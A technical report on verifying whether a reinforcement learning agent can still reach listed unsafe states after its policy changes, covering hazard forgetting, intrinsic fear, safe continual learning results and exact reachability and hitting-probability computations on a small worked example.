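# Verifying whether unsafe states are still reachable after a reinforcement learning policy changes

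## Policies, unsafe states and a small example

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Engineers use it for tasks such as robot control and automated driving, where some outcomes, such as a collision or a fall, are unacceptable whatever the reward. An agent that has learned to avoid such an outcome can stop avoiding it after further training (hazard forgetting). Before the agent is redeployed, the people responsible for it want to know whether its current behavior can still lead to any of the states they have already listed as unsafe.

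### The decision process and the policy

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and a transition function P(y | x, a), which gives the probability that action a in state x leads to state y. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds because, as Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, one can always enlarge the state to include the relevant past.

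A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, or a distribution over actions, in each state, and π(a | x) is the probability of action a in state x. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually between 0 and 1. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.95, the agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

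With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of its full size, so a policy can earn a high return and still carry a real risk of a late accident. The probability of that accident needs a separate calculation without discounting.

Many agents learn action values, Q(x, a), which estimate the return from taking action a in state x, and derive a policy from them. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value. An ε-greedy policy does the same, except that with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. A Boltzmann policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(x, a)/α), where α is called the temperature. The probabilities are nearly equal when the temperature is high and concentrate on the best action as it falls.

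### Fixing the policy gives a Markov chain

With the policy settled, no choices remain open, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with set probabilities. Its transition matrix is

P^π(x, y) = Σ_a π(a | x) · P(y | x, a).

The sum combines the randomness of the environment with that of the policy, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes for policies that choose actions at random. A greedy policy always chooses the same action in a given state, so only the term for that action remains.

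*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) covers a case of realistic size, a trained policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The tool, also called COOL-MC, starts from the initial state, looks up the action the trained network chooses, adds every state that could follow, and repeats the process for each new state. It therefore builds only the 27,856 states that this policy can reach. Under this policy, the probability that some bridge fails is 3.55%, although the best possible policy in the same model would reduce it to zero. The 3.55% figure is exact for the model, but an engineer can learn little from it about any actual bridge because Gross invented the deterioration rates.

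### Corridor and Ledge

A much smaller model, with five states, is enough to show most of the difficulties. From Start, the agent goes to Corridor or Ledge. Corridor leads to Goal. Ledge leads to Goal with probability 0.99 and to Pit with probability 0.01. Pit is the unsafe state, meaning that the harm has already occurred there. Goal and Pit are absorbing, so an agent that enters either stays there. The old policy π always takes Corridor. The new policy π' takes Ledge with probability 0.2.

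| Transition | Under π | Under π' |
|---|---|---|
| Start → Corridor | 1 | 0.8 |
| Start → Ledge | 0 | 0.2 |
| Corridor → Goal | 1 | 1 |
| Ledge → Goal | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ledge → Pit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Goal → Goal, Pit → Pit | 1 | 1 |

The hitting probability is the probability that the agent, starting from a given state, ever enters an unsafe state. From Start, it is 0 under π. Under π', the only route to Pit has probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or one run in 500. Over 1,000 independent runs from Start, the chance of entering Pit at least once is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%.

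Only the transitions out of Start differ between the two columns. The old chain also had the 1% chance of a drop from Ledge, but Ledge was unreachable under π.

The result also depends on how the agent turns its learned values into actions. Suppose π' is a Boltzmann policy that makes Corridor four times as likely as Ledge. If the agent instead acts greedily on the same values, it always takes Corridor, and the hitting probability returns to 0. If the policy stays Boltzmann but the temperature doubles, the ratio falls from four to two, Ledge gets probability 1/3, and the hitting probability rises to about 0.0033. The learned values are the same in all three cases, so a safety claim has to be stated for a specific rule for choosing actions as well as a specific network.

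### Why a result about π does not carry over to π'

A policy can change because operators give the agent a new task, revise the reward or train it for longer; *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) mentions shifting objectives, drifting dynamics and new tasks. A policy can also change without any change to the network's weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents with fixed parameters whose actions change with the interaction history in their input. This report counts all of these changes as policy updates.

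An update can also move a policy towards an unsafe state because the riskier route has a higher expected return. Suppose that reaching Goal by Ledge gives a reward of 10, reaching it by Corridor gives 9, and falling into Pit gives −50. Ignoring the discount, Ledge has an expected return of 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4, which is more than the 9 for Corridor, so training for reward will push the policy towards Ledge.

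A proof that π is safe covers the states π can reach. If π' chose exactly as π does in all of those states, the two chains would be identical from Start onwards and the proof would still hold. There is little reason to expect this after an update to a neural network. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the greedy action changes in DQN, a standard value-based agent, on Atari video games. It changed in roughly 10% of states after a single gradient update (one adjustment of the weights). When asked how many updates a 10% change would take, more than 50 practitioners gave a median guess of 1,000. Even on Pong, late in training and with performance already flat, about 5% of the greedy actions changed with each update. This happens partly because training on a small batch of states also alters the network's output in states outside the batch,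 an effect that *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses. Many of these changes may be harmless, and Schaul and colleagues did not measure safety.

A good score after retraining also does not show whether unsafe states are still reachable. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that repeated runs of the same training can produce policies that earn similar returns but behave and fail differently, which makes safety validation unreliable.

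The most direct evidence comes from Anisimov and colleagues, who trained agents on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice. They then fine-tuned the agents without any safety constraint on a second layout, with the holes elsewhere, and tested them again on the first. The greedy action was still safe in 88% of the safety-critical states, those in which at least one available action can lead directly to an unsafe state, but only 10% of episodes were safe. In a second grid world, Poisoned Apple, the greedy action was safe in 93% of the safety-critical states and every episode was safe. These are averages over ten training runs on very small grids, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Counting bad choices does not show whether unsafe states are reachable, because a few can make most episodes unsafe if they lie on the agent's path but have no effect otherwise.

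### The question, stated exactly

The inputs are a set U of unsafe states, a start distribution μ₀ (the probability of beginning in each state), the transition function P and the new policy π'. The horizon H is the number of steps over which the claim is supposed to hold. The quantity of interest is

h_H = Pr(s_t ∈ U for some t ≤ H), with s_0 drawn from μ₀ and every action drawn from π'.

One can ask whether h_H is above zero, how large it is, and for which horizons H. In the example, h_1 = 0 and h_2 = 0.002. The value stays at 0.002 for every longer horizon because the agent has been absorbed in Goal or Pit by the second step. Knowing that π' is safe over one step is therefore useless here, since the policy can reach an unsafe state on the second.

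The start distribution matters as much. If half of all runs began on Ledge, the old policy would have a hitting probability of 0.005. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses a set of starting states instead of a distribution and requires that no trajectory from any of them ever reach an unsafe state. This is stricter because a rare start counts as much as a common one. Some other senses of "reachable" cover what the agent could do under any policy at all, whereas the quantity above covers only what it can do under π'.

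### Three kinds of change

When only the policy changes, π becomes π' while P and U stay the same. The environment can also change, which alters P, and people can change their minds about what belongs in U. A change of reward affects none of these until someone trains on the new reward.

Data collected under the old policy may not show that the environment has changed. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study robots and other machines in which an actuator weakens while the current task makes no use of it. In the cases they call dormant, the distribution of trajectories under the current policy is the same before and after the fault, so passive observation cannot reveal it. The same happens in our example if the ledge crumbles and the chance of falling from it rises from 0.01 to 0.5. Runs under π look the same as before, but the hitting probability under π' is now 0.1,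 fifty times what the old transition probabilities would give. A check of π' therefore depends on an accurate P, and records made under π may contain no information about the parts of P that have become important.

The opposite confusion can also happen. When an agent starts acting differently, it sees different things, so its logs may look as though the world had changed. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls this mainly "virtual drift", because the best action in each circumstance is still the same. It reserves "real drift" for cases such as a robot that used to be rewarded for touching an object and is now punished for it.

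Faulty inputs count as policy changes here. Gross altered the calendar year fed to the bridge-maintenance network so that it always appeared to fall in the last four years of the plan. The network and the bridges' deterioration probabilities stayed the same, but the network chose different actions in the same true states. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%.

The unsafe set U can also change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that most methods fix their safety constraints at design time and assume they remain valid after deployment. If the agent's owners decide that standing on the ledge is itself unsafe, the hitting probability under π' rises from 0.002 to 0.2, even though the agent's behaviour has not changed.

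### False negatives and false alarms

An incorrect result is either a false negative, where the check reports that an unsafe state is unreachable but the agent can reach it, or a false alarm, where the check reports that the state is reachable but the agent cannot reach it.

Both errors are easy to produce with Corridor and Ledge. If we run π' from Start 100 times, the probability that no run ends in Pit is 0.998^100, or about 82%. Concluding from those runs that Pit is unreachable would be a false negative. If we instead ignore the policy and search the whole MDP, we find a path from Start to Pit through Ledge. This search flags π as well as π', which is a false alarm because π never reaches Pit.

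A false negative usually does more harm than a false alarm. It puts a dangerous policy into service, and the mistake may go unnoticed until there is an accident. A false alarm leads to further analysis, retraining or the loss of a policy that was fine. Formal methods therefore tend to accept false alarms. Many compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. Marzari and colleagues warn that such bounds may be too coarse to show whether a property holds. The test that Anisimov and colleagues use is similarly one-sided, because a high score proves that the greedy action is safe but a low score is inconclusive.

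Favoring false alarms over misses has a limit, since a check that always returns "reachable" has no false negatives but is useless. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless delay, it makes sense to hold back a policy whenever the chance that it is unsafe exceeds roughly one in 1,000. The ratio can be smaller when the update was meant to repair some other fault, because a false alarm then keeps the faulty policy running.

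## How agents return to dangers they had learned to avoid

The Corridor and Ledge example did not explain how the new policy π' arose. Ordinary training can turn a safe policy into one like π' even when the task, reward and environment stay the same. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016; revised 2018) gave an early account of how this happens. The process begins when an agent learns to avoid a danger and therefore stops collecting data about it.

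### How the evidence disappears

Lipton and colleagues studied DQN, which keeps past transitions in a replay buffer. At each update the algorithm draws a small random batch from the buffer and adjusts the network so that Q(x, a) moves towards the target

r + γ · max_b Q(y, b),

where r is the reward and y is the next state. The buffer usually has a fixed size, so new transitions push out the oldest.

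Suppose a greedy DQN agent falls into Pit a few times early in training. The value of Ledge drops, and the agent settles on Corridor. From then on, each run adds two transitions, Start to Corridor and Corridor to Goal. If the buffer holds 10,000 transitions, 5,000 runs replace every record of Ledge and Pit. As training continues, each update for Corridor also slightly shifts the network's value for Ledge, and no data from Ledge correct the error. If that value drifts above the value of Corridor, the agent takes Ledge again. Only one trip in 100 ends in Pit, so the agent may use Ledge many times before another fall teaches it to stop.

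A bigger buffer delays this but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the buffer keeps everything, and 100 of the first 10,000 transitions lead into Pit. After a million transitions, those 100 make up 0.01% of the data, and a batch of 32 contains one of them about once in 300 updates. Random exploration adds new transitions into Pit, but only by causing accidents. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes Ledge in 5% of runs and falls in one run out of 2,000.

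Examples of a danger can become much rarer in an agent's data once the agent learns to avoid it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human oversight on Atari games, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe while an agent was first learning Pong. After 200,000 frames, when the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate was about one in 100,000.

A tabular learner does not forget in this way because it stores a separate number for each state and action. The entry for Ledge changes only when the agent takes Ledge, so it stays low while the agent keeps to Corridor. Lipton and colleagues point out that such a learner eventually converges on the best policy, although the standard proof requires it to keep trying every action, including the dangerous ones. Tables become impractical when there are very many states, but any method that shares parameters between states can forget,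 even a linear one. Changing the network architecture therefore does not solve the problem.

### A test in Pong

*Trial without Error* also directly tests whether continued learning is the cause. Part of the Pong screen was off limits. A person blocked every move into it until a classifier trained on that person's decisions took over. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. It mastered the game but kept attempting the forbidden move, an average of 0.012 times per episode.

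The rate rose to 0.079 when the researchers made the agent always take its most probable action, which suggests that choosing actions at random from a distribution was not the main cause. When they set the learning rate to zero, so that the weights stopped changing, the rate fell to 0.003 with random choice and to zero without it. During normal training, the probability the network gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3, long after the agent had mastered Pong.

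This is good evidence that the updates cause the relapses. It does not show how much of the effect comes from missing data and how much from the general churn in greedy actions that Schaul and colleagues measured.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called intrinsic fear, which stores information about danger outside the network that chooses actions. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm adds the last k states before it to a list of danger states, where k is called the fear radius, and adds the episode's earlier states to a list of safe ones. A second network, the fear model, learns to tell the two kinds of state apart. Half of each of its training batches comes from the danger list, so it keeps training on old danger states even when catastrophes become rare.

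The fear model's output d(y) is an estimate of the probability that state y will soon lead to a catastrophe. The algorithm subtracts it from the learning target, which becomes

r + γ · max_b Q(y, b) − λ · d(y),

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. The agent can then learn to keep away from a danger without running into it again.

The fear radius is hard to choose. In Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave a high probability of danger only in the last five moves, when a penalty came too late for the agent to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked better, but early episodes lasted fewer than 20 steps, so every state in them counted as dangerous. The researchers therefore raised the penalty gradually over a million steps.

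Lipton and colleagues' simplest experiment was Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the edge. The position runs from 0 to 1, and each move changes it by 0.01 plus random noise of about the same size. A DQN agent quickly found a nearly optimal rule: climb when below some threshold and step back when above it. With further training, it alternated between this rule and always climbing, and its death rate settled at a constant level. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues call this immortality, but the claim can hold only over a limited time. Because the noise is Gaussian, an arbitrarily large slip is always possible, so the player will eventually fall under any policy.

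In Cart-Pole, an ordinary DQN agent typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. The better runs with intrinsic fear had a few hundred, even with the short radius. Lipton and colleagues also tested whether the relapses came from learning about one policy while following another, as DQN does. A variant that learns about the policy it follows relapsed too. Replaying failures more often than other experiences did not improve on ordinary DQN.

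The Atari results are less clear. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Intrinsic fear considerably improved the results in Asteroids and Freeway. In Freeway, plain DQN earned no reward in the few thousand episodes allowed. In Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear scored much higher than those without it but lost lives at about the same rate. They had fewer catastrophes early on and later accepted more in return for reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed fear penalty.

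The 2018 revision adds two theorems that bound how much return the agent loses because of the fear penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy for the original reward is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, the best policy for the penalized reward earns at most λε less per step on average, where λ is the penalty weight. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. The second theorem allows for errors in a fear model learned from a limited number of examples. An appendix adds a term for the difference between the states that successive policies visit, because each fear model learns from data gathered under the previous policy. Neither theorem bounds the hitting probability of a network that is still training.

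The method also requires someone to recognize each catastrophe when it happens, and the agent must experience some catastrophes before it can learn to avoid them. Lipton and colleagues expect the method to fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. The method's danger list covers the routes by which earlier policies reached catastrophes, but a new policy may reach the same unsafe state by another route.

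Other researchers have stored past failures differently. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. Starting some episodes from the initial states of failed ones made the agent steer more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. Shperberg (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, stored unsafe state-action pairs in a database and blocked the agent from repeating them. The database is separate from the policy, so training cannot erase it.

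### When the task changes

Lipton and colleagues trained on tasks that stayed the same. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions during training and recorded both performance and safety violations. In two of their three simulations, a running robot (HalfCheetah or Ant) must stay under a fixed speed limit while it loses or regains legs every million steps. In the third, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and tipping it incurs a cost.

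The researchers compared eight algorithms, with five training runs each. PPO, a standard method, takes no account of safety costs. Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, limits each update and tries to keep the expected cost below a set level. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is a method against forgetting. After the agent has learned task A, with weights θ*, EWC adds a penalty to the loss L_B for the next task:

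L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (κ/2) · Σ_i F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)².

The constant κ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how strongly weight i influenced the old policy's choices. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the actions the old policy took. Coursey and colleagues estimated it from the last episode of each task. The penalty discourages changes to weights with a large F_i and leaves the others free to change.

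This penalty protects against hazards less than it may appear to. States that the old policy never visited contribute nothing to F_i, so the penalty does not directly protect the agent's behavior there. Consistent avoidance also lowers F_i. Suppose a single weight, the log-odds of Corridor over Ledge, sets the probability p of taking Corridor. Then F_i equals p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when p = 0.8 but only 0.001 when p = 0.999, so the penalty for a given change in the weight is smallest when the old policy was most reliable. Anisimov and colleagues, comparing EWC with their own method, SafeAdapt, note that EWC offers no formal guarantee.

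Coursey and colleagues also tested two EWC variants of their own. Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC gives less weight to costly behavior when it calculates F_i, so the agent can unlearn that behavior more easily. The table gives their results for five of the algorithms. Forgetting is the normalized loss of reward, or of task success for the arm, when a task comes back. Cost is the total safety cost during training, averaged over visits to a task.

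| Algorithm | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah cost | Ant forgetting | Ant cost | Arm forgetting | Arm cost | Arm success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 | 0.440 | 112,210 | 89% |
| CPO | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 | 0.560 | 68,818 | 85% |
| PPO with EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 | 0.366 | 130,253 | 88% |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 | 0.070 | 25,014 | 14% |
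| Cost-Fisher EWC | 0.221 | 6,294 | 0.006 | 11,209 | 0.510 | 126,259 | 79% |

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, state that reducing forgetting does not reliably preserve safety. Their source is Coursey and colleagues, so the survey adds no independent evidence, but the results in the table support the statement. Adding EWC to PPO reduced forgetting for Ant and the arm, yet the average cost rose by 20% and 16% respectively. These increases may be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs and tasks. For the arm under PPO, the standard deviation of the cost was more than twice its mean. CPO forgot the most in all three simulations but had a far lower cost than PPO for both running robots.

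But "forgetting" in the table means losing reward or task success. PPO never trained on the safety cost, with or without EWC, so it had not learned to avoid the danger in the first place. EWC helped it retain the ability to run fast, which broke the speed limit. The comparison shows that an agent can retain a skill and still be unsafe, but not whether an agent that has learned to avoid a danger will later return to it.

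The results from the arm are better evidence on that point. When the task changed from the faucet to the button, violations under CPO rose sharply, although the rule about the mug was the same. Coursey and colleagues plot this rise but do not give a figure for it. The agent could have been violating the rule because it had not yet learned to get past the mug on its way to the button. However, violations rose again when the button task came back later in the sequence. The agent had practiced the task for two million steps by then, so forgetting is a more likely explanation for the second rise.

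Safe EWC avoided these rises, but it completed only 14% of the arm's tasks, against 85% for CPO. An arm that seldom reaches its target may have fewer chances to knock over the mug, so inactivity may explain some of the apparent safety. The loss in performance was smaller on HalfCheetah, where Safe EWC earned about 20% less reward than PPO with EWC and reduced the cost by 94%.

The gain in safety came from the cost penalty in the reward. When Coursey and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward to the loss function, the HalfCheetah results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last decimal place. They suggest that the penalty was too weak there. The results would also match if the added term had no gradient with respect to the policy's weights, because it then could not have affected learning.

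*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, also reports that CPO forgot more than PPO with EWC. Zhou and colleagues describe a more encouraging result for a robot trained with both a safety constraint and a penalty on changes to important weights. The robot adapted with less forgetting and kept its average costs under control, although individual accidents can still happen when the average is acceptable.

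### Forgotten skills in language models

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found a similar loop in language models. They trained models on a fixed set of logic, mathematics and programming problems, using a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A problem contributes nothing to the update if its answers are all right or all wrong, so the model's current abilities determine which problems it learns from.

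For each problem, the researchers tracked the model's chance of answering correctly in a single attempt. Attained gain is the average rise from the starting value to the best value reached so far, and unrecovered loss is the average fall from that best value to the present one. Net improvement is attained gain minus unrecovered loss. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics produced an attained gain of 28.2 percentage points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5. Accuracy therefore rose by 10.7 points overall, while the model lost much of what it had learned on particular problems.

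Shen and colleagues also isolated the effect of data order, which the experiments of Lipton and colleagues had not separated from other factors. They saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained fresh copies of the model on them, either in their original order or shuffled. The answers and training settings were the same, but the original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. The largest gap was for a Llama model on programming, where the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The order in which a changing policy produces its data can therefore cause forgetting by itself.

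Replaying old successes during reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3-8B-Base's unrecovered loss on mathematics from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised its final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. These figures describe forgotten skills and can't be used to estimate how often a model returns to a hazard, because none of the tasks includes an outcome comparable to a collision and the replay buffer holds only correct answers.

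Forgetting a skill also affects later training differently from forgetting a hazard. On number puzzles, a model that had stopped finding correct answers had none left to reinforce, and its accuracy stalled at 31.8%, compared with 58.6% when it replayed old successes. An agent that forgets a hazard will eventually run into it and be penalized again, so it can relearn the danger, but only after another accident.

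## What "reachable" means and how to decide it exactly

With a finite model of the environment and access to the new policy's choices, engineers can calculate whether the agent can still reach an unsafe state, without waiting for another accident. They first have to define "reachable", because people use the word in at least four senses, and the answers can differ for the same policy.

### Four senses of "reachable"

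In the most basic sense, an unsafe state is reachable if at least one path with positive probability under π' enters it. In practice, people often care more about whether the probability of hitting an unsafe state exceeds some threshold, either at any time or within a stated horizon. A third sense concerns the environment more than the policy, and asks whether any policy could guarantee avoiding the unsafe states from the agent's current state. If none could, the agent is in a state of unavoidable failure.

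For an agent at Start in the Corridor and Ledge example, with a threshold of one in 1,000, the answers are as follows.

| Question | Under π | Under π' |
|---|---|---|
| Does some path enter Pit? | No | Yes |
| Is the hitting probability above 0.001? | No | Yes (0.002) |
| Is it above 0.001 within one step? | No | No |
| Could some policy guarantee to avoid Pit? | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the same in both columns because always taking Corridor is safe, whichever policy the agent follows. The existence of a safe policy is therefore not evidence about whether π' is safe.

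A finite horizon is enough to determine whether a path to an unsafe state exists. In a model with n states, the shortest such path never visits the same state twice, so it has at most n − 1 steps. The probability of reaching an unsafe state, however, can keep rising as the horizon grows. Suppose Goal sends the agent back to Start for another trip, and each trip still carries a risk of 0.002. The probability that the agent has fallen passes one half on the 347th trip, and without a horizon it is 1. A safety claim about a task that never ends therefore usually needs a horizon to be useful.

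Verification tools need these requirements in a formal language. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL formula can require that the agent eventually collides with probability at most 0.01, or that, with probability at least 0.99, the agent avoids collisions until it reaches the goal. An agent that never moves meets the first requirement but not the second, because "until" requires it to reach the goal.

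### When every action has some probability

Many trained policies give every available action a positive probability. Examples include ε-greedy policies with ε above zero, Boltzmann policies, and any network that ends in a softmax, which turns the network's outputs into positive probabilities that add up to one. If both π and π' are of this type, the update cannot change which states are reachable in the basic sense.

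The reason is that P^π(x, y) adds up the terms π(a | x) · P(y | x, a) over all actions. If every π(a | x) is positive, the sum is positive exactly when at least one available action can lead from x to y. That condition does not involve π. The policy graphs of π and π' are therefore identical, and both are the graph of the whole MDP. (This holds in exact arithmetic. A computer may round a tiny probability to zero.)

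Suppose the old policy had taken Ledge once in a million runs instead of never. Pit would be reachable both before and after the update, but the probability of hitting it would rise from 10⁻⁸ to 0.002, a factor of 200,000. A yes-or-no search would not detect that change, so for policies like these, engineers have to calculate the probability. If they will deploy the agent greedily, they can check the greedy version instead, because it allows only one action per state and its graph can change with an update. That result does not cover an agent that keeps exploring after deployment.

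The check also has to use the same greedy rule as the deployed agent, including what happens when the network's highest-ranked action isn't available in the current state. In that case, Gross's tool, COOL-MC, takes the first available action in alphabetical order. A robot that stops instead has a different policy graph, even with the same network.

### Searching the policy graph

For a known finite model, graph search can determine exactly whether an unsafe state is reachable. The search starts with a list of every state where a run can begin. It repeatedly takes a state off the list, looks up the actions π' allows there, and adds every possible next state that it has not already found. If it finds an unsafe state, it stops and returns the path to that state. If the list runs out first, no unsafe state is reachable.

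Under π, the search goes from Start to Corridor to Goal and stops without examining Ledge. Under π', it also finds Ledge and then Pit, and returns the path Start, Ledge, Pit. The search examines each state at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions it explores.

The search depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If the ledge crumbles and the chance of a fall rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the answer is still correct. But if the model leaves out the transition from Ledge to Pit, the search will return "unreachable" for Pit under π', which is a false negative.

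The search can also run backwards, as *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes* describes. It starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state that has a transition into the set. Under π', the set grows from Pit to Ledge and then to Start, while Corridor and Goal stay outside. States outside the final set have exactly zero probability of reaching an unsafe state. A backward search gives the answer for every possible start at once, but it may spend most of its time on states the agent could never visit.

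When no unsafe state is reachable, a certificate of this is a set of states that contains every start state, contains no unsafe state, and has no transitions leading out of it. Someone else can verify the certificate without repeating the search. Under π, {Start, Corridor, Goal} is such a set.

### Calculating the hitting probability

Let h(s) be the hitting probability from state s under π'. It satisfies

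h(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise h(s) = Σ_{s'} P^π'(s, s') · h(s').

These equations can have more than one solution. In the example, the equation for Goal is h(Goal) = h(Goal), which every number satisfies. If h(Goal) = c, then h(Corridor) = c and h(Ledge) = 0.99c + 0.01, so

h(Start) = 0.8c + 0.2 · (0.99c + 0.01) = 0.998c + 0.002.

With c = 1, every state has a hitting probability of 1, even Goal, which the agent never leaves. With c = 0, h(Start) is 0.002, which is correct. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that setting every value to 1 always solves the equations, and that the true probabilities are the least solution.

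To see why, let h_k(s) be the probability of entering an unsafe state within k steps. h_0 is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and substituting h_k into the right-hand side of the equations gives h_{k+1}. Any non-negative solution x is at least as large as h_0. Each substitution preserves this order because the coefficients are non-negative, so x is at least as large as every h_k. Since h_k rises towards h as k grows, x is also at least as large as h.

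In practice, a backward search first sets h to 0 for every state from which no unsafe state is reachable. The remaining equations then have exactly one solution. In the example, only Ledge and Start are left, with h(Ledge) = 0.01 and h(Start) = 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002.

For large models, programs often calculate h_1, h_2 and so on until the values settle, a method called value iteration. Each h_k is also the exact answer for a horizon of k steps. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a common stopping rule, which is to stop when no value changes by more than a small tolerance. This rule can produce a serious false negative. For example, an agent might wait in one place, and at each step fall into Pit with probability 10⁻⁷, reach Goal with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stay put. The true hitting probability is 0.5, but the first iteration changes the estimate by only 10⁻⁷. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶,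 the calculation stops there and gives the risk as 10⁻⁷.

Interval iteration avoids this error by computing a second sequence that decreases from 1 and stopping only when the two sequences are close together. In the waiting example it would need tens of millions of steps, but it would not stop early with a wrong answer.

Chatterjee and colleagues also provide a way to verify an upper bound without trusting the program that produced it. Values x between 0 and 1 are upper bounds on the hitting probability in every state if putting them into the right-hand side of the equations increases none of them. In the example, x could be 1 for Pit, 0.01 for Ledge, 0.003 for Start and 0 for the other states. The right-hand side for Start is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, which is below 0.003, and the other values stay the same, so the hitting probability from Start is at most 0.003.

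Rounding errors can make this test unreliable, so the researchers round in the safe direction and check the result with exact fractions. They added the method to Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker (a program that calculates such probabilities from a model). They also wrote a separate checker and proved it correct with a proof assistant. A lower bound needs more evidence, because setting every probability to 1 also passes the reversed test. Showing that a policy is safe requires only the upper bound.

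### Reusing an old result

A proof that π is safe still holds for π' if the two policies agree in every state in R, the set of states π can reach. R contains no unsafe state because π is safe.

The proof is by induction. Every run starts in R. If the agent is in R after t steps, π' gives it the same action probabilities as π would, so π could also have reached the next state, which is therefore in R too. The agent thus never leaves R, so the behavior of π' outside R doesn't matter. The two policies don't have to agree exactly within R either. It is enough that every action π' allows there leads back into R, because R is then a certificate for π' as well.

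A single changed action at a visited state can break the rule. In the example, R consists of Start, Corridor and Goal, and the change at Start alone lets the agent reach Ledge. If the policy had changed only at states outside R, the proof would still hold, however many of those states were affected.

The rule will seldom apply after further training of a neural network. If each update changed 10% of greedy actions, roughly the rate Schaul and colleagues measured, and the changes were independent across states, the chance that 50 visited states all keep their action after one update would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This estimate is rough because real changes are not independent and the visited states may be more stable than others, but training usually involves many thousands of updates.

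The old search can still save some work when the rule fails. Engineers can query π' at each state in R, find the states where it allows a transition out of R, and search onwards only from those. If this search finds no unsafe state, π' is safe. If it finds one, they must check whether π' still reaches the state where the path left R, since a change earlier on the route may have diverted the agent.

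Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, developed a probabilistic relative of the reuse rule for changes in the environment. They start from an existing certificate, a function C over states that is at most 1 at the start, is high on unsafe states, and on average decreases as the system moves towards its target. The chance of ever reaching a region where C is at least K is then at most 1/K. If something has changed in a known region, the method assumes the worst and treats every visit there as a failure. A system that used to succeed with probability at least ρ still succeeds with probability at least

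min(ρ, 1 − 1/K),

where K is the lowest value of C in the changed region. The formula applies when K is at least 1, and otherwise no guarantee survives.

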